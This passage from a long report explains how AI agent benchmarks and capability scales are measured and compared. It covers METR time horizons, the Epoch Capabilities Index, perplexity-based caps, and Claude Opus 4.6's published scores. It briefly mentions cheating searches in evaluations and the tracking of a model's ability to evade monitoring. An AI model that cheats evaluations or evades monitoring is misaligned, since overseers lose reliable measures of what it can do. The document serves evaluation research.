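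Reliability was far higher, between 0.935 and 0.994, when Hardy and colleagues ranked complete agents, each a specific model paired with a specific scaffold. A leaderboard can therefore help readers choose an agent without being a good guide to which model is better. They also found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters for capability thresholds.

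To rank models on agent tasks in general, they recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. With the same number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The general finding about scaffolds is much better supported than the estimate for any one benchmark.

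### METR's confidence intervals

No simple formula gives the error bar for a time horizon, so METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a different set of tasks. METR picks task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next pick, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each chosen family, and then with the attempts at each task. It then fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the error bar.

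The bootstrap draws whole task families first, so it accounts for related tasks. It also covers chance variation in both the runs and the selection of tasks. In an article on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives a typical error of about a factor of two in each direction.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate because some of the reshuffled suites contain very few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails. The upper end is also more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it depends on extending the curve well past the data.

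In an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These results, which the interval doesn't show, are good evidence that it could do some day-long tasks, even though the suite couldn't measure its limit.

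### The argument over 14 tasks

The December 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argued that people were drawing big conclusions from very few tasks. The best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours. METR's curve put its 50% horizon at about an hour, lower than its success rate on the one-to-two-hour tasks would suggest. By the Wilson formula, failing six out of six is compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. The six tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been avoiding cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, the failures would be weak evidence of how well the model programs.

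The post also points out that the task descriptions are public, and that many of the tasks involve machine learning or cybersecurity, which developers want their models to get better at anyway. A company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

METR's staff accepted much of the criticism about the number of tasks but disputed the post's suggestion that the exponential trend comes from the shape of the fitted curve. One employee fitted a different curve and still got an exponential trend. The post also claimed that the relationship between task length and success rate would look very different without the shortest questions. A commenter removed those questions and found that success rates fell with task length at almost the same pace, though the data fit the line less closely.

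METR also argues that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than they appear from the separate intervals. If the suite's eight-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every strong model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons will be off by less than either horizon. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the published intervals include this shared error. A reader with METR's data could repeatedly resample the tasks, fit both models to each resampled suite, and count how often one model has the longer horizon.

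This helps only to the extent that the models have similar strengths. Opus 4.6 gained far more than other models from the public RE-Bench tasks. METR reports that it passed 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed at most half. METR found no sign of cheating or memorization and suspects that the gain is simply a result of a few tasks carrying so much weight. It describes the error in comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

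### How modeling choices move a horizon

METR's bootstrap varies the data but always fits the same kind of curve. In March 2026, METR tried other reasonable choices and estimated how much each would change the results for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not stated | Yes |
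| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% | No |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Down for most recent models | No |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps down 30% for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps up 20% | No |
| Weighting of task families | Less than 10% | Less than 10% | No |

METR's fitted curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

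When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

One fix is to give every model the same slope. METR found that this version made the best predictions on task families left out of the fitting. Fithian confirmed that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures, and got even better results with a more flexible curve.

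Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's intervals, so they don't overturn its results. But most also lowered the 50% horizons of the strongest models, so 12 hours is probably somewhat high for Opus 4.6.

### When to call two scores different

The table gives the smallest score gap that would rarely arise by chance between two separate tests with the same number of tasks. It assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that each is attempted once.

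| Tasks in each test | Scores near 50% | Scores near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 731 | 5 points | 3 points |

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points, which is enough to call the scores different. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The difference is about four tasks out of 500, which is too few to tell from the totals which model is better.

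Two scores can differ by more than chance would likely explain even when their error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. For example, scores of 75% and 69% on 484 tasks have overlapping intervals, but the gap is 6 points, and chance alone would rarely produce one larger than 5.6. If both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can usually detect an even smaller gap.

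The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that luck could explain as proof that two models are equal. If model A leads by 5 points with a margin of error of 14, it could be anywhere from 9 points behind to 19 points ahead, and only testing on more tasks would narrow that range.

Leaderboards can also mislead, because readers use them to compare many models at once. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two would appear different at the 95% level by chance.

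Time horizon estimates usually have an error of a factor of two in each direction, so two independent estimates must differ by a factor of about 2.7 to be statistically distinguishable. This threshold is somewhat lower when the estimates share tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, and its error bar was much wider than usual. Lee concludes that nobody could tell from this result whether progress had sped up. The long-run trend is much more certain. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is 80 times as long.

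Claims of very high reliability need the most data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. Even 300 consecutive successes on unrelated tasks would show only that an agent's failure rate is probably below about 1%.

When comparing a model with a capability threshold, the top of the uncertainty interval matters more than the score. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold for the High level on the debugging test, but its interval reaches 88%. If that threshold were 80% or 85%, there would be a real chance that the model's true success rate exceeded it.

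## Converting scores to a common scale

The surest way to compare two models tested on different benchmarks is to run both on the same tasks. A cheaper way, which exam boards have long used, is to estimate every model's position on a single scale. This can work even for two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

### How item-response theory links two tests

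A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item-response theory deals with this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. If a student's ability equals a question's difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A third number, the slope, sets how fast that chance rises as ability increases.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of their formula:

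score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small improvement in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentler slope.

In this invented example, models A and C have no benchmark in common, but both share one with model B.

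| | Benchmark X, slope 1 | Benchmark Y, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | Not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

The log-odds of 27% and 73% are about −1 and 1. Dividing the difference in log-odds by the slope gives the difference in capability, so B is two units above A on benchmark X, and C is one unit above B on benchmark Y. C is therefore three units above A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 88% for C on X and less than 1% for A on Y.

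The example takes the slopes as known, but in practice evaluators have to estimate them from the scores of other models. If Y's slope were 1, C would be four units above A. The link also assumes that B is equally good at both kinds of task. If B's developer had trained it heavily on problems like those in X, B's lead over A would be too large, and so would C's.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models are hard to place on the common scale. By August 2026, the index used about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

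Only some of the original benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, test agents. Many others are question-and-answer tests, such as WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. A high score on the index is therefore evidence of general ability but only indirect evidence of autonomy.

Epoch AI ran the models itself on five benchmarks and collected the other scores from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different setups, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Converting the scores to a common scale doesn't remove the differences in scaffold, number of attempts and token budget between the original evaluations.

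The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60. Epoch AI's public index uses different units and puts GPT-5 at about 150. Ratios between capability values are therefore meaningless, and it would be wrong to conclude from 2.65 and 1.60 that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4.

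Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version has better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. As with time horizons, readers should check that the index values they compare come from the same version.

A single number can't show that a model is unusually good at one kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Someone choosing a coding agent would learn more from reliable coding results than from the index.

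The choice of benchmarks also affects the weighting. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would roughly double its weight without changing its questions. Fitting the model to individual questions would avoid this, but only averages are published for many benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, analyzes individual questions to identify which abilities a benchmark measures.

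### The versions that companies and METR compute

Anthropic's version of the index combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can't recompute it because they don't have the internal scores.

Models that appear on both Anthropic's scale and Epoch AI's (Ho and colleagues, 2025) can be used to check how well the two agree. Two shared models fix the zero and the unit, and any others test the conversion. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists seven of Anthropic's scores. The table below matches them to Epoch AI's, using GPT-4o and o3 as the two fixed points. One unit on Epoch AI's scale then equals 29.7 points on Anthropic's.

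| Model | Capability in Ho and colleagues | Converted to Anthropic's scale | Anthropic's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 127 (fixed) | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.81 | 128.2 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1.97 | 132.9 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.5 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 140.4 | 140 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 142.2 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 149 (fixed) | 149 |

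The other five values agree to within two points, which is surprisingly close for indices built from different benchmarks. But all seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, so this comparison can't show whether the values also agree for Anthropic's recent models, where its internal tests may have more influence.

Comparing scores from Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's index without converting them can mislead. The two nearly agree on o1, at 142.67 and 142.5, but differ more on o3. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, while Anthropic puts it at 149, outside that interval. The step from o1 to o3 is therefore 4.4 points on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 on Anthropic's. Epoch AI's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate the step looks like less than four months of progress using Epoch AI's scores, or more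 than five using Anthropic's.

METR also has an index, called MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues explain in an appendix to their November 2026 update. MCI needs the same check before anyone compares its values with Epoch AI's or Anthropic's. The check uses two models to align the scales, then tests whether a third model's converted score matches its published one. OpenAI has published a different kind of long-run measure, based on how well its models predict text.

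### Human time as a rival scale

An index value has no meaning outside the index, whereas most people have some idea of what a two-hour task involves. Ho and colleagues tried to get the best of both by converting capabilities into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (METR measured 5.4 on its first suite), 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (measured at 56) and 181 minutes for GPT-5 (measured at 138). These estimates are off by factors of about 1.3 to 1.5, so the conversion is accurate enough to place a model roughly but not to rank two models with similar horizons.

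In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* converted scores from nine other benchmarks into time horizons. The benchmarks cover fields such as science, mathematics, programming and computer use. For benchmarks with results for each task or difficulty level, METR fitted the usual curve. For those with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average from its own suite, and looked for the horizon at which the curve would predict that score.

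The assumed slope can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent scores 80% on a benchmark whose tasks all take people 30 minutes.

| Slope | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.3 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.5 hours |
| 1.2 | 67 minutes |

All three rows use the same score. The error is largest when the agent's score is far from 50%, because the horizon is then far from the length of the tasks. On METR's suite, where the correct horizon was known, the shortcut's estimate was usually within 25% of it and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a much steeper slope, where it overestimated o4-mini's horizon.

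The human times were often rough as well. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question, and for another he timed himself solving a sample. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of human demonstrations by the human success rate of 72.36% to allow for failures.

METR put the time horizons of the best models at between 50 and 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured with a different method, doubled about every 20 months. The horizons are long out of date, but the differences between fields show why one field's horizon can't be used for another.

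Some benchmarks don't fit this scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of how much work it can do because answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 could do it. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

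Even on METR's own software tasks, equal steps in human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. In October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. They found that the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which makes early gains in horizon easier than later ones.

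The correction mostly affects older models. Six of the 26 had METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves are nearly the same as the old ones.

Fithian and Nguyen also compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores from their model, before any conversion to human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be better as a measure of ability than as literal human times.

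None of this covers tasks beyond that suite's 30-hour limit. Difficulty might level off again for tasks that take people weeks, and a modest improvement would then raise horizons sharply. Fithian and Nguyen suggest plotting difficulty against human time whenever a suite adds longer tasks, as METR did the following month.

### Whether any scale has equal units

According to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, no scale of AI capability has units that represent the same amount at every point on the scale, as degrees Celsius do. If so, readers can't tell from these scales how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

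Lewis separates two steps in interpreting a score. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, and the second goes from there to the ability people care about. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, even if both steps are imprecise. But both steps would have to be almost exact to conclude that the first student is 50% better.

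The size of a unit on Epoch AI's index depends on the choice of an S-shaped curve. With this curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit. Other curves fit the data about as well. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, and it explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve.

Statisticians can give the units a firmer meaning by using only tests with the same slope, so that one unit changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Lewis accepts this but calls the result "the right ruler for the wrong thing", since it measures success at benchmark questions. Statisticians can instead drop the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve. The scale then applies to more data but gives only a ranking.

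Time horizons are measured in minutes, but treating minutes as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's horizon, so that one upgrade would count as more progress than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is 1.3 doublings, which seems more reasonable, but the data don't show which scale is right. Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so that steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

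The argument matters most for claims about acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Lewis suggests another explanation for both accelerations: the two scales may have started to favor reasoning models at about the time those models appeared. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus more on reasoning, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's suite also joins short, simple tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply.

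Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the benchmarks could have become steeper while the index still measured a real acceleration. Another reason for caution is that when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The same doubt applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, since part of the evidence is a change in the slope of an index.

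Stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another changes the gaps between models but not their order. Lewis notes that index values and simple ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. People can also tell which of two gaps is larger when the gaps are very unequal, such as a minor update and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But if one model is better at coding and the other at images, even their ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks.

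Differences on the index predict scores on particular benchmarks, and anyone can test those predictions. But a ten-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of intelligence or research ability.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a scale that doesn't use benchmarks. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

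In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set common safety standards. Perplexity doesn't depend on a scaffold, a success criterion or a number of attempts, so it avoids most of the problems with agent scores. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematics problems once loss fell to about 0.76. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models well enough.

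In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good results. Developers can change it by choosing different training data or a different test format. And a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

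The first drawback is easy to see in four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o1 and o3 both score well above it on the index. Loss therefore does not even rank models correctly when they have had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

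Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own private code. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model could both have a loss of 0.80 and still differ greatly in quality, just as they could with equal debugging scores. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. To compare the values, both companies would have to test on the same text, which neither had used for training.

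Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose trained networks anyone can download, Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would slow progress by at most half. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, because developers under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

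In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed perplexity as one measure among several, a position close to Kaplan's. Kaplan wants to track AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and its effect on the speed of AI research, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's proposal has no outside verifier, so other companies would have to trust each developer's measurement of its own loss.

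## Comparing published scores for one model, Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is a good worked example because unusually many outside parties tested it.

### The collected scores

Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's system card. METR measured the model's time horizon on the 228-task suite described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and Stanford AIMS Lab collects the RE-Bench runs from that work. Scale AI and CAIS each ran the public set of SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's score on that set appears in online notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Epoch AI and McFadyen and colleagues at AISI show their results in charts and give no figure for Opus 4.6 in the text, so their rows list only the setup.

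| Who ran it, suite and subset | Score | Success criterion | Attempts per task | Token budget or other limit | Reasoning effort | Scaffold | Human baseline | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 80.84% | All tests pass | 25 | Not stated | Max | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified, 45 hard tasks | 21.24 tasks (47.2%) | All tests pass | 10 stated, but see below | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Estimates of over 1 hour per task | Not stated |
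| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 89 tasks | 65.4% | All tests pass | 15 | The benchmark's time limits | Max | Terminus-2 | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, low-level optimization task | 190 times as fast | Best speed-up | 30 | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's standard one | Estimate of 8 hours for 200 times | Not stated |
| Anthropic, second internal research suite | 0.6124 | Weighted partial credit | 30 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
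| Anthropic, SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 53.4% | All tests pass | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Scale AI, SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 51.9% | All tests pass | 1 | 250 turns, no cost cap | "Thinking", level not stated | mini-SWE-agent | None | ±3.6 points |
| CAIS, SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 56.7% | All tests pass | Not stated | 100 minutes | Not stated | Terminus-2 | None | Not stated |
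| METR, time horizon, 228 tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes | Pass or fail; cheating fails | 6 or 8 | Token and time limits, sizes not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Contractors' times and estimates | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| METR, RE-Bench runs | 97.4% | Match an average expert | 7 or 8 | As above | Not stated | Not stated | Experts working 7 to 9 hours | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, 484 tasks | Chart only | All tests pass | Not stated | 2 million new tokens, 20 million reread | Not stated | Simple loop with three tools | None | Not stated |
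| AISI, SWE-bench Pro, first 100 tasks | Chart only | Any submission passes | 5 with feedback, 5 without | 30 million tokens | Extra-high | Simple loop | None | Not stated |
| AISI, Terminal-Bench 2.0, 86 tasks | Chart only | Any submission passes | 5 with feedback, 5 without | 10 million tokens | Extra-high | Simple loop | None | Not stated |

Only Epoch AI and McFadyen and colleagues give a token budget, and theirs are the rows without scores. Readers can still take Epoch AI's score from its chart and compare it with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 80.84% is about 404 of 500 tasks. On Epoch AI's 484 tasks, the same results would give a score between 80.2% and 83.5%, depending on how many of the 16 missing tasks Opus 4.6 solved.

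The card probably gives the wrong number of attempts for the 45 hard tasks. Anthropic defines the threshold as an average over ten trials, but ten whole numbers can't average 21.24. An average of 21.24 is possible with 25 runs (531 / 25), so the figure probably comes from the same 25 runs as the full score. In that case, Opus 4.6 solved about 84% of the other 455 tasks.

The scores from Anthropic's safety tests may not describe the released model exactly. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different stages of training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. It has also revised the system card since publication. After a better search for cheating, it lowered the model's score on a web research benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73%, so people quoting different versions of the card may give different numbers.

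Scores on the optimization task could easily mislead a reader who doesn't know which scaffold was used. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, another page of online notes, lists a 399-fold speed-up for the newer Mythos Preview. Comparing 427 with 399 would make the older model look better, but Mythos Preview used the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is between its 399 and Opus 4.6's 190.

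### SWE-bench Pro: comparable as it stands

Anthropic (53.4%) and Scale AI (51.9%) tested Opus 4.6 on the same 731 tasks and used the same rule for success. Scale AI made one attempt per task. Anthropic averaged five attempts per task for Mythos Preview and probably did the same for Opus 4.6, which would make its score less noisy without changing what it measures.

Scale AI's interval runs from 48.3% to 55.5% and includes Anthropic's score. Because Scale AI and Anthropic used the same tasks, a stricter check considers only random variation between runs. If a third of the tasks could have a different result from run to run, as with GPT-5 on some of METR's tasks, two single runs would rarely differ by more than about 3 points. The two scores differ by 1.5 points, so they are consistent.

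This doesn't prove that their setups were equivalent, because Anthropic's scaffold and limits are unknown and any differences could have canceled out. The scaffold can change this model's score. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests whether agents can answer questions about a codebase, Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 with Claude Code and 30 with mini-SWE-agent.

Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports Opus 4.6's best score from three scaffolds, so that score shouldn't be compared with those from the other three parties without an adjustment.

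### RE-Bench: comparable after a correction

Claude Opus 4.6's 97.4% on RE-Bench and the 62.2% that Stanford AIMS Lab lists for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, almost certainly cover different sets of runs. The lab's page describes a benchmark of seven environments.

The 97.4% score seems to cover only the five environments in METR's current suite. It corresponds to 38 passes in 39 runs. METR reports separate pass rates for four environments, with 100% for three and 86% for the Scaling Law Experiment. Six passes in seven runs would give 86%, and eight passes in eight runs in each of the other four environments would bring the total to 38 in 39.

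METR's figures make it possible to calculate Opus 4.5's score on the same five.

| Environment | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Rust problems | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Fifth environment | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **97%** |

Opus 4.5's 62.2% must include other runs, possibly from METR's first suite, which had all seven environments. After the correction, the improvement is 57 points instead of 35.

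The correction doesn't measure how Opus 4.6 would do on the two missing environments. If it failed eight runs in each, its pass rate over all seven environments would be 69% (38 / 55).

### Hour-long tasks: not comparable

Anthropic's 45 hard tasks and METR's time horizon both seem to measure work that takes people hours, but they give very different impressions of Opus 4.6. The model solved 47% of the hard tasks, which SWE-bench's reviewers estimated would take more than an hour each. METR puts the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, meaning it is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long.

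METR's curve gives a more precise measure of the gap. The model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Together with its 50% horizon, this implies a success rate of 81% on one-hour tasks and 66% on four-hour tasks. The predicted rate falls to 47% only when tasks take about 14.5 hours.

We don't know how long METR's contractors would need for those 45 tasks. SWE-bench's reviewers did not count the time needed to learn the code, and in METR's comparison, contractors new to a project took about 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes three hours for someone who knows the code could therefore take a newcomer 15 hours or more, which would remove the conflict.

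Faulty tests could also explain some of the gap. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in most of the difficult Verified tasks they audited, and it isn't clear how many of these 45 are affected. Until someone times newcomers on the tasks and checks the tests, the two results neither support nor contradict each other.

### What the model could do alone

The scores are good evidence that Opus 4.6 could often complete self-contained technical work that would take a person several hours, as long as software could check the result. But it was much less dependable than its 12-hour horizon might suggest. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was about 70 minutes, and it failed nearly half the tasks on SWE-bench Pro.

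Opus 4.6 did make good use of long attempts. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that it did better in one long attempt than in ten short ones with the same total number of tokens. An agent that could only work in short bursts would be unlikely to show this pattern.

None of the scores in the table shows whether the model could take over a researcher's job. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and its automated tests didn't establish whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic would have ruled out that ability if the model had scored below 0.6 on the second research suite, but it scored 0.6124. On the hard Verified tasks, it fell 1.26 tasks short of a lower threshold for software engineering.

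Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolds and tools. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and found that they had pictured an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. This final count is weaker evidence than it looks because the card mentions no similar check of the other eleven.

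The employees' comments are more informative. Employees said that with some help, the model sometimes did a week of entry-level work in less than a day, but that it struggled to revise its plans and keep track of large codebases. Anthropic also found that the model failed some real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The benchmarks in the table mostly avoid these difficulties by giving the agent a clear goal and a limited amount of code.

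### Where the parties disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement about Opus 4.6 comes from measuring different kinds of work. This is clearest in the comparisons with Opus 4.5.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | 4 hours 53 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |
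| RE-Bench, five environments (METR) | 40% | 97% |

The first row alone suggests no improvement, while the last row suggests a very large one. Both can be true because Opus 4.6 was especially good at optimization problems, which are common in RE-Bench and rare in SWE-bench. Anthropic's own optimization tests also showed large gains. In one, Opus 4.6 made the training of a small language model 34 times as fast, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution.

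RE-Bench also accounts for much of the increase in the time horizon. Without the public tasks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes while its estimate for Opus 4.5 changes little, so the ratio between them drops from about 2.5 to about 1.5. Even the lower ratio is uncertain because METR's intervals are wide.

There is one real conflict, and it concerns how Opus 4.6 compares with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the public set of SWE-bench Pro.

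| Who ran the test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Leader |
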